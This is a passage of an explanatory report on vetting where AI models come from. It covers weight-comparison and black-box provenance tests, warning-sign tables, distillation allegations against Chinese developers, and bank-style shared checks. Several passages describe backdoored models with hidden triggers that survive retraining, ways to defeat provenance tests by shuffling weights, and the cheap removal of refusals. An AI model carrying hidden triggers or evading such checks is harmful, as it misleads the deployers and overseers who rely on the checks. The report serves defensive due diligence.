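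The study doesn't reconstruct how NVIDIA trained its models, because two models can resemble each other when they share training data, a teacher, a tokenizer or an architecture. It also doesn't show where the training data came from, whether the original developer still has access to a model in use, or whether that use is secure. The catalogues are hand-picked, several Nemotrons are close variants of one another, and the groups depend on NVIDIA's documentation being correct.

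### What university researchers have found

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights to test whether the models are related. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, whose order doesn't affect the output. The random numbers that a developer starts with largely determine which unit ends up in which position, so unit 5 in one model has no particular connection with unit 5 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the pairs line up by position, the models are related, though the test doesn't show which came first or whether both descend from a third.

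They tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, of which six were trained from scratch and the rest descended from those six. The test correctly found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. One related model, Llemma, had received extra training equal to 37.5% of its base model's training. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, wasn't independent of Meta's Llama 2.

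A developer can defeat the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's output unchanged but destroys the line-up. Zhu and colleagues built another version that pairs the units using two different sets of measurements and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling affects both pairings in the same way, so it no longer helps. This version lacks the mathematical guarantee of the original, but it separated the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also works on models with different architectures, and identified which layers of an older Llama model Meta had reused in two smaller ones. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained copy, though someone with more money could replace more blocks.

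The researchers also trained two almost identical models on the same data from different random starts, and the test found no link between them. That result is correct if the test is meant to show whether weights passed from one model to the other, but it also means the test can't detect shared training data. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, while Cisco counts it as related. A company told that two models are "independent" should ask which definition the tester used.

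Researchers have also tried to recover whole family trees. The 2024 paper *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* used weights to rebuild the published history of five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It reports one mistake, which was to place version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 when the two were siblings. The method is normally set up to treat a derivative as more specialised than its parent, so the researchers had to specify that later versions were more general. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model might not know which assumption to make.

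More recent work addresses some of these gaps. Methods that name a single best match can mislead when a developer has merged several models, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to produce a list that includes all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. A company would have more models to investigate but would be less likely to miss a parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a quicker method that compares the words rated likely partway through a model's calculation, but the paper covers only 32 models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals, which tends to survive further training. That pattern might be a poor guide if someone had deliberately removed the refusals, as people cheaply did with Zhipu's model.

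In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) listed tools for tracing the origin of harmful open-weight models as a research priority. Their report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

### When a company can't see the weights

A customer of a hosted model can only send it prompts and study the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) showed that this can be enough to detect that one model was derived from another. The researchers gave a model and its suspected parent the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word was hard to guess, and counted how often both produced the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes match too, so the researchers also counted the model's matches with a set of other models. They concluded that the model was a derivative if it matched its suspected parent significantly more often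 than it matched any of the others.

Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the reported relationships were real, and 80% to 90% of the real relationships were found. Heavy further training can hide a relationship. Two medical models trained separately on similar text could look related when they aren't, especially if the comparison set contains only general models.

The method is hard to use on a product like Composer 2. The models in the test had no more than 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the developer wasn't trying to avoid detection, and a seller who hides a base model may well be trying to. Cursor's customers would have faced a further problem, because they could use the model only through Cursor's software, which may add instructions to each request. Cursor's own training was also far more extensive than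 any that Zhu and colleagues tested, and unlike Cursor's customers, they had the weights.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) addresses the problem of surrounding software by studying how a coding agent works. It summarises the agent's behaviour as 272 features and looks for the closest match among models whose behaviour the researchers have already recorded. The scores rank these candidates but don't give the probability that a match is right. If the agent's model isn't among the candidates, the method can still return the closest candidate as a match. A match also doesn't show that two models share weights.

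Most customers of hosted models can't use VAIL's method for comparing model families, because it needs the model's scores for all possible next tokens. Hosts usually return only text, or scores for a few likely tokens.

It is much easier to find out whether a hosted model has changed since the company approved it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from VAIL that sends 800 short requests to a model, usually every few hours, and compares the answers with earlier ones. In tests, the system needed only one check to detect a secret switch to a model from another family, a newer version or a compressed copy, or a change in the software running the model. Only a small adjustment to how much randomness the model used took longer to detect, at 18 checks.

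The researchers then watched several companies that hosted the same Kimi model. In November 2025, the version hosted by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, stayed completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's version showed a change. In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. An alert therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the host has swapped the model, but a company checking the model can compare the date of the change with the host's explanation.

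### Why there is no passport for a model

No authority can confirm a model's origin the way a government can confirm a passport. The publisher writes the model card and signs the file itself. Possible fines from the European Commission give some developers a reason to be honest, but the Commission doesn't certify the origin of individual models.

Cisco compares its kit to a DNA test, which is a closer analogy than a passport. A DNA test can show that two people are related if both provide samples, but not what either of them studied at school. Similarly, a model's weights contain no list of its training texts. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat a passage it memorised, which shows that the passage was in the training data but doesn't reveal the rest. Weight tests also can't detect training text written by another model, and similar behaviour doesn't prove that there was any. For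 undisclosed training data, a company can rely only on the developer's records and word.

How much the tests help depends on what the supplier has said. Suppose the supplier of the hospital coding agent named its base model and let the software company's engineers compare the weights. A strong match would support the supplier's statement, and the company could lower its uncertainty score. If the supplier instead refused to name a base and a scan found no match, the company would have learned very little, because the real base might be missing from the database, and the uncertainty score should stay at 3.

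## Which warning signs should trigger a closer look?

A bank can't investigate every payment, so it uses red flags to decide which ones to question. A company that vets AI models could do the same. In the tiered scheme, someone would ask about a red flag before it affected the model's tier. If nobody could explain it, the uncertainty score would rise to 3, which moves most deployments up a tier. A few signs need a faster response, such as leaving a file unopened.

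A useful warning sign is common among models with serious hidden problems and rare among the rest. Suppose a company looks at 1,000 models, ten of which have such a problem. A sign that appears in half of those ten and 2% of the others would flag about 25 models, five of which have a problem. A sign that appears in 60% of both groups would flag 600 models, only six of which have a problem, so a flagged model would be no more likely to have one than any other. These numbers are invented, but some popular warning signs are also about as common in models without serious problems as in models with them.

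The table proposes ten signs. The costs are rough estimates.

| Group | Sign | First response | Cost of checking | Can a dishonest publisher avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | The format can run code when someone opens the file | Get a weights-only copy from the same publisher | Seconds | Yes, by hiding the problem in the weights instead |
| File | The hash differs from the publisher's | Don't load the file until the publisher explains | Seconds | Yes, with control of the download page |
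| File | Someone else has taken over the publisher's name | Return to a copy from the original owner | Minutes | Not easily |
| Publisher | Nobody can trace the publisher to a person or company | Ask for an identity, or choose another model | Minutes | Yes, with an invented identity |
| Publisher | The publisher or its owner is on a sanctions list or the US Entity List | Ask a lawyer | Minutes | Yes, through another company |
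| Publisher | The host won't say which firms process requests | Keep confidential data out | One email | Yes, by lying |
| History | The base model is unstated, or evidence contradicts the stated one | Set the uncertainty score at 3 | An email, then perhaps days of testing | Sometimes |
| History | The licence conflicts with the base model's licence | Ask a lawyer | Minutes, if the base is known | Yes, by hiding the base |
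| History | Someone makes a specific, credible allegation of unauthorised distillation | Ask the developer and test the model | Hours | Yes, by keeping quiet |
| Behaviour | Quality or refusals change sharply on particular topics | Test further and keep the model away from those topics | Hours | Yes, with a secret trigger |

### The file

Some older model formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, and security companies have found malicious files of this kind on public model-sharing sites. Testing the model's answers doesn't protect against this, because the code runs before anyone asks the model a question. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the weights, so a company can usually avoid the risk by downloading a copy in one of them. Many honest developers published in the older formats, so an older format is only weak evidence of bad intent.

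A hash that doesn't match the published one is a rarer warning sign. There may be an innocent reason, such as a publisher correcting a file and forgetting to update the page, but waiting for an explanation takes little effort.

A takeover of a publisher's name is harder to notice. Software often fetches a model by publisher and model name, so if a publisher closes its account and a stranger obtains the name, the software may fetch the stranger's file. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this risk in 2025. A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of each approved model and recording the copy's hash.

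File checks are worth doing on every model because they take almost no effort, but they can't find a problem that somebody put into the weights during training.

### The publisher

An anonymous publisher may be a hobbyist who doesn't want to appear in a company's records. Anonymity may be fine for a model that sorts files on an isolated computer, but nobody would be accountable if the model turned out to have a hidden fault.

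The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. The department added Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, in January 2025. The listing limits what Americans can send to Zhipu but doesn't by itself forbid them to download its models, so a buyer who finds a listed developer should ask a lawyer. Sanctions can be much stricter and may forbid all dealings. Checks for Entity List entries and sanctions should both cover every known developer in the chain, because a listed company's model may reach the buyer under someone else's name.

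Customers of a famous publisher may also not know who handles their data. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. One of them was an engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, who had entered internal code and working login details. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of relaying requests from selected users of coding tools.

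Anthropic competes with Moonshot and DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. But it was unusually well placed to know, because the requests arrived on its own service. It said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers. 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry outside office hours. 林 advises buyers to ask which companies process requests, when the provider switches to another model, and where it stores the data. A provider could lie, but a written answer at least gives the customer something to enforce.

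### The history

The tiered scheme already gives a model an uncertainty score of 3 if its base model is unknown. A disputed base model is harder to judge. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI published a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub about similarities between a Huawei model, Pangu Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory replied a day later that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). A company considering such a model shouldn't have to rely on the word of an unfamiliar accuser or of a developer with a stake in the answer. If it can get both sets of weights, its engineers can compare them, although such tests are sometimes wrong.

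Licence conflicts are easy to find once the company knows the base model. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. If a developer fine-tuned K2 and published the result without this condition, a large company could unknowingly breach the original licence. The harm is legal and falls mostly on big users. DeepSeek set a good example by listing each base model's licence in the documentation for its small R1 models, which it trained from Qwen and Llama bases.

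### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named six Chinese companies and alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object that the companies used proxies and other routes to get around American developers' terms and geographic restrictions.

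| Company | Models it allegedly trained or improved | American models it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and K3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude and GPT |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GLM family, according to Anthropic | Claude and GPT-5.5 |

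Anthropic's report, published two days later, attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. In a June letter to senators, Anthropic had alleged that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

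DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the companies named in the accusations, did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation was a neutral technique, that American firms had also distilled Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). CSET, which translated the ministry's reply to earlier accusations, points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries did it widely.

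After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X in July that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted experts who said that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The timing makes it implausible that Fable shaped all of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out a short final stage that used Fable's answers.

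The advisory is more specific than those earlier accusations, but it has problems. The agencies say DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the original R1 in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions, but a deployer can't tell which allegations apply to the file it downloaded. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The agencies also name Kimi K2 and K3 but not K2.5, the model Composer 2 is built on.

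The advisory's three main recommendations are that American AI developers detect suspicious use, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The third also matters to deployers, because if developers follow it, some distilled models will have learned from deliberately spoiled answers, and nobody outside the developer will know which answers those were.

### Should a disputed training source count like unexplained wealth?

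A bank can turn away a risky customer with an unexplained fortune without proving that the money came from crime. Applying the same rule to models would mean rejecting any model whose developer couldn't disprove an allegation of distillation.

Such allegations are worth taking seriously because a developer who conceals one part of a model's history may conceal others, and because capabilities may pass to the student without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about them, and that Claude's safeguards don't transfer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also warned in April that distillation can strip out guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Both had an interest in making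 this argument, but a company can test for missing safeguards without settling who copied whom.

Another worry is that a model may inherit hidden traits. In 2025, researchers, including some at Anthropic, found that a student model could pick up its teacher's preferences from seemingly unrelated data generated by the teacher, such as lists of numbers. The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights. A student that starts from different weights is less exposed to it, but can still learn mistakes and habits visible in the teacher's text.

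The comparison with banking fails because the checks have different purposes. A bank asks where money came from because it is supposed to keep criminal money out, whereas a deployer mainly wants to know what the model will do and whether using it is lawful. On lawfulness, the distillation allegation is mostly about a breach of contract between two other companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. That could change, and a deployer that depends on the accused company's future releases might lose them to sanctions.

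Distillation is also hard to disprove. A bank customer can hand over a sale contract, but no document shows that a developer never used Claude's answers, and comparing weights won't help because distillation doesn't copy them. And the accusers are often competitors. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, though he objected to doing it without permission.

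A disputed source should therefore be a weaker warning sign than unexplained wealth. The company should ask the developer about teacher models, test the model's refusals and check for legal developments, but the uncertainty score can stay at 2 if the base model is known. The score should rise to 3 if the developer has denied using another company's outputs and specific evidence about that version contradicts the denial, because a false history is a concern whatever the teacher model was.

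### Behaviour on particular topics

The concern that a model might behave well until something triggers it predates chatbots. In 2017 researchers at New York University planted a backdoor in a system that recognised American road signs. After they retrained the system to read Swedish signs, the trigger still made it less accurate. Later experiments found that backdoors in language models can also survive retraining.

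Ordinary tests can't find a trigger nobody knows about, but they can show that a model performs worse on whole subjects. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when the request mentioned something the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unintended side effect of training, but a company using the model would get the same flawed code whether or not anyone intended it.

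To look for this, engineers can send many pairs of requests that are identical except for the topic. Suppose a model writes insecure code for 10% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests that mention a sensitive topic. With 30 requests of each kind, engineers would expect about three failures against six, which could easily be chance. With 200 of each, they would expect 20 against 40, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Software can grade much of the output, so standard checks on a model that will write code could realistically include this test.

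It is also worth testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a later developer can cheaply remove its refusals, as happened with Zhipu's model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far more likely than the American models it tested to comply with harmful requests once someone used a common method to bypass their safeguards. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is a reason to test DeepSeek's current models, not evidence about how they behave. Developers' own scores are a poor substitute for independent tests. Meinhardt and colleagues report that CAISI found many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' published results.

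### Is country of origin a warning sign?

The case for treating a Chinese model as suspicious starts with Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the country's rules for public generative AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The intelligence law matters most when a Chinese company holds the customer's data. The content rules can affect the model's weights, because a developer may train the model to avoid certain subjects, and those effects remain when someone else runs it.

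Some developers also have close links to the state. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Z.ai began at Tsinghua University and has both state and private investors. They also mention reports that some DeepSeek executives face travel restrictions, and warn that a serious AI incident could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. But DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Checking the publisher would reveal this difference, which a country label hides.

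The label is even less useful for judging the two risks companies usually fear, remote access and data exposure. Those depend on who hosts the model, receives the requests and controls the updates. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, while Huawei sells access to DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa. Both arrangements would get the same label, although only the South African customers depend on a Chinese host. In the relaying that Anthropic alleged, employees of Chinese companies chose a Chinese model, but their documents ended up with an American company.

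Inherited behaviour depends on the weights and the training data, but a model's country label can hide both, as it does for many of the Nemotron models. Cisco argues that country labels produce blind spots and false equivalences. For instance, a rule against Chinese models could let through an American derivative of the weights it was meant to exclude.

Country can still prompt more specific questions. If a Chinese company hosts the model, the buyer should ask what data it receives and whether Chinese authorities could demand it. If a Chinese company trained the base model, engineers should include politically sensitive topics in their tests, even when the product has an American name. Where no ban applies, Chinese hosting or training doesn't have to put the model in a higher tier.

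### Signs that would fire all the time

Chinese models are also too common for a company to flag them all. In September 2025, 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face had a Chinese base, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, so a company choosing among them would flag most of its options. An automatic flag for alleged distillation would be nearly as bad, because the agencies' list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models have been the basis for more new derivatives since early 2025 than the main American and European models. The two flags would also mostly pick out the same models, so a reviewer might mistake them for two independent reasons for concern.

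The table also leaves out missing training data, which would flag nearly every model on Hugging Face.

A model naming the wrong maker is a poor warning sign, even if it seems dramatic. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, some users who asked in Chinese what model it was were told it was Qwen. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, concluded that the likely cause was a bug in how the model identified itself, perhaps made worse by stray training data or by proxies that sent users to a different model. The internet is full of text in which chatbots introduce themselves, so a model can pick up another's name without being distilled from it.

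Banks have found that people stop reading alerts when there are too many of them. A company can guard against this by recording what happened each time a warning sign came up. If a sign has come up 40 times and never changed a decision, the company should drop it or narrow it. For example, it could narrow "Chinese base model" to "Chinese base model in a product that answers questions about politics". The narrower sign would come up far less often, and engineers would know what to test.

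## When can a company rely on checks done by others?

In the hospital example, engineers might spend 25 hours tracing one coding agent's base model. Every other buyer of the agent would have to repeat that work, and many wouldn't have the skills to do it. It would take much less work overall if somebody trustworthy checked the model once and everyone else used the result. Banks can already share some of their checks this way, under conditions that FATF sets.

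### FATF's conditions

CFATF's copy of *Recommendation 17* sets out the rule. A country may let a bank use another firm's work to identify a customer, find the beneficial owner and establish what the account is for. Monitoring is not on the list, so the bank still has to watch the account itself. Three conditions apply to the bank:

- It must immediately get the information that the other firm collected. A note that the customer passed is not enough.
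- It must take steps to make sure that the other firm will hand over copies of the identity documents on request and without delay.
- It must satisfy itself that somebody regulates, supervises or monitors the other firm, and that the firm has its own measures for checking customers and keeping records.

Governments should also consider country risk when they decide where the other firm may be based. Banks in the same financial group can face looser conditions if a regulator supervises the whole group's controls.

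A bank that relies on another bank's checks is still ultimately responsible for them. Suppose the sisters who own the restaurant open an account at a second bank, which relies on the first bank's checks. If the first bank missed that somebody else controls the business, the second bank has to answer to its own supervisor for the mistake.

Recommendation 17 covers relying on another firm's checks, but not outsourcing them. A firm that a bank relies on usually knows the customer already and has followed its own procedures, while a contractor follows the bank's procedures on the bank's behalf and under its control. For AI models, a company that accepts an audit report the developer already had would be relying on somebody else's check, but a company that hires a laboratory to run the company's test plan would be outsourcing. A company that relies on an existing report has no say in how thorough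 the audit was.

FATF's conditions apply fairly well to AI models. The deployer would need the name of the base model, the test results and the hash of the file the auditor examined, since findings about one version are weak evidence about the next. Secretive suppliers might object to sharing these details. Cursor, for example, might have let an auditor inspect Composer 2 under a confidentiality agreement, but a certificate with only the words "origin verified" would not have helped a customer with an internal rule against Chinese models. The condition about supervision is the hardest to meet, because no authority supervises firms that check where models come from.

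### How well did regulated firms do their checks?

FATF expects firms that set up companies for other people to identify their customers, and a bank may be able to rely on those checks. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so. The researchers and their assistants posed as 21 invented customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email asked for a company that nobody could trace to its owner. Some customers looked harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism.

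About 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. These percentages exclude the many firms that never answered, and the experiment can't show what those firms would have done.

The researchers also varied the wording of their emails to see what made firms more careful. Their summary, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), reports that mentioning international law made no significant difference. Emails that hinted at terrorism or mentioned the American tax authority got fewer offers of an anonymous company, but also fewer replies that followed the rules, perhaps because nervous firms didn't write back. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply, which is a bad sign for any scheme in which the person who wants a clean result pays the checker.

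A firm's country was a poor guide to how careful it was. In Sharman's earlier trials, firms in tax havens were much more likely than others to insist on an authenticated passport copy. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* reports that an American radio journalist repeated the exercise in 2012. A firm in Belize followed the rules, while one in Delaware sold the company without asking any questions. Most American company-formation agents had no legal duty to identify customers, so FATF's condition about supervision would have ruled them out, but it would not have ruled out firms that had such a duty and ignored it.

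Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020–21, which brought the total to more than 12,000 approaches. Some of the same researchers have since tested banks. The method would also suit tests of AI auditors. A supervisor could fine-tune a well-known model, rename it, submit it under an invented company's name and see whether the auditor identifies the base model.

### Shared services that banks built

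Banks have also tried to pool their checks in a single service, usually called a KYC utility. The reasons, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project*, are that separate checks duplicate work, make customers supply the same information several times, and let criminals take advantage when one bank doesn't know what another has found. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* (2022) cites an estimate by the consultancy Capgemini that sharing could save a firm up to half the cost of collecting customer data, but calls such calculations "tenuous".

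Singapore's central bank began work on a utility in February 2017, but its head, Ravi Menon, announced in November 2018 that the project was pausing. The banks had made good progress in aligning their procedures and connecting the utility to their own systems, but it would have cost them more than it saved (Menon, 2018, *Singapore FinTech*). According to Vixio, the project went over budget on building the platform, moving the banks' old records onto it and changing the banks' own technology and workflow. Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project* reports that the participants' differing needs also made the project longer and more complicated. The banks' association concluded that building one complete service for every kind of client had been too ambitious, and suggested starting smaller.

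The Nordic project was slow rather than unaffordable, at least at first. Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank set up a joint company in 2019, after a money-laundering scandal at Danske Bank's Estonian branch. In *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019), Swedbank promised a commercial launch in 2020, but the company, by then called Invidem, opened in September 2021. According to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*, it collected data from company registries, stock exchanges and the customers themselves, verified the data and sold it to banks. It gained its first client from outside the founding banks in April 2022 (Constantinovici, *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*, 2022). Invidem appears to have closed since, although the date and the reasons are unclear.

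Commercial providers also struggled. Bloomberg announced in April 2019 that it was leaving the business, and Refinitiv, a financial data company, followed in June. A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution* says Refinitiv's service was believed to have too few customers and high running costs.

The registry run by SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, did better. By June 2019 it had 5,100 banks, and SWIFT was about to let 2,000 companies join, according to TXF's *Identity crisis (and the SWIFT way out?)* (2019). Anne-Claire Gorge of the French bank Société Générale told TXF that nobody minded SWIFT holding the data centrally because everybody trusted it. Euromoney's *Swift KYC registry opens to corporates* reports that SWIFT hoped its non-profit status would help it succeed where others had failed.

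Ownership can't be the whole explanation, since banks also owned Invidem and backed the Singapore project. The scope of the service probably also mattered. SWIFT gave its members a standard place to upload and share their information, but each bank still made its own decision about the customer. Singapore had a similarly limited success with MyInfo, a government service that lets residents share official records about themselves. Menon said that more than 20 financial institutions were using it for more than 110 services. The Singapore project that failed tried to handle the whole process for companies, which are much more complicated than individuals.

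An AI equivalent could therefore start with facts that every deployer needs, such as hashes, base models and licences, and leave the risk rating to each deployer. Vixio points out that banks' customers have to consent before a utility shows their data to many firms. An AI equivalent would avoid this problem for open-weight models, because their weights are already public, but the developer of a closed model would still have to agree.

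### One model, thousands of deployers

A central check can save more work for a popular AI model, which may have thousands of deployers, than for a company with accounts at three or four banks. Suppose 2,000 deployers want to trace the same model's origin. At 25 hours each, as in the hospital example, they would spend 50,000 hours in total. If a central checker instead spent 500 hours on a much more thorough check, and each deployer took two hours to read the report and confirm the hash, the total would be 4,500 hours, or 91% less.

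Each deployer saves 23 hours, so the 500-hour central check saves time overall once 22 deployers use it. With the same figures, four banks sharing a customer would save only 92 hours, far less than the check takes. Real banking checks cost different amounts, but having few banks per customer may help explain why the savings in Singapore didn't cover the costs.

The saving is a smaller share of the total when the total includes the work that each company must do itself. In the hospital example, tracing the base model took only 25 of the 80 hours. Across 2,000 deployers, the central check would cut the total from 160,000 hours to 114,500, or by 28%. Sharing a light check that takes an hour would save almost nothing.

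Central checking also means that one mistake can affect every deployer. Suppose the model has a hidden base that each deployer would have a 20% chance of missing, and the central checker a 5% chance. If the 2,000 deployers checked separately, about 400 would be fooled, but the other 1,600 would find the problem and could warn them. With a central certificate, there is a 95% chance that nobody is fooled and a 5% chance that all 2,000 are. The average number of deployers fooled falls from 400 to 100, but if the central checker misses the hidden base, no deployer will be in a position to warn the others.

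Separate checks would give less protection than this suggests, because the deployers' mistakes would overlap. If they all used Cisco's tool and the real base model wasn't in its database, they would probably all miss it. If they all relied on one certificate instead, they would share every mistake in it, and a dishonest developer would only have to fool one checker.

A few repeat checks would remove much of this risk. If 20 of the 2,000 deployers still did the full 25 hours, they would add less than 500 hours of work in total. Each would have an 80% chance of finding the hidden base, so at least one would almost certainly find it, as long as they used different methods. They would also need somewhere to report what they found.

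### Who could check models?

No organisation does this job for AI models now, but several do similar work. Their terms vary, so the table describes the usual arrangement.

| Candidate | Who pays | What it checks now | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | Users of the site's paid services | Files, for malware and unsafe formats | Mostly the deployer |
| Cloud marketplaces | Customers, through usage charges | Which models to offer, and the security of the hosting | Depends on the contract, often the customer for another firm's model |
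| Government evaluators | Taxpayers | Abilities, safeguards and security of selected models | Usually the deployer |
| Private auditors | Whoever hires them, often the developer | Whatever the contract specifies | The auditor may owe something to its client, but rarely to strangers |

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face hold the weights, so they could compare every new upload with known base models and publish the result next to the publisher's own account. At present they are more like company registries. *Corporate digital identity* (Leung, Nolens and colleagues, 2022) explains that many registries lack the resources to verify what companies submit, so they publish it unchecked, and that many have no power to remove false entries. Registries can compel companies to file information, whereas a website can only set rules for its users. A site would also risk a dispute with the publisher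 whenever it wrongly labelled a model "closely matches Qwen". Even so, an automatic label would be a useful source for light checks.

Cloud marketplaces, which sell access to many developers' models, are in a better position than their customers to check where a model came from. They often hold weights that customers can't see, and they can refuse to list a developer that won't name its base model. But they earn money when customers use the models, which gives them a reason not to ask. Judging by Palantir's objection to GSA's clause, they are also unlikely to accept liability voluntarily.

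Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, and their findings, such as CAISI's on DeepSeek's models, are useful to any deployer. But a good result on abilities or safeguards wouldn't reveal that a model was built on an undisclosed base model. Governments also choose which models to examine for their own reasons, so they might never examine a small company's obscure derivative. An evaluation doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use, and a deployer that treated it as a guarantee would probably have no claim against the government.

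Private auditors could examine any model, including closed ones. Software companies already use a similar system for security, in which an accounting firm examines a cloud provider's controls once and the provider shows the resulting SOC 2 report to its customers. The weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the auditor. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. A group of deployers could instead choose the auditor and share the cost, but they would have to keep companies that didn't contribute from reading the report for free.

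Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The White House announced this on 3 December, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits therefore seem to be about how each company manages safety, and nothing announced so far would make them certificates of where particular models came from.

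The audits could become more useful to deployers if the standards required each company to keep a record of base models and teacher models, and required the auditors to test that record. An auditor at Nvidia could then see records for the Nemotron models that customers can't see, and one at SpaceX could do the same for Composer. But the auditors would answer to the companies that hired them, and the list includes none of the Chinese developers whose models often turn up under other names.

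### How far to rely, and who should pay for mistakes

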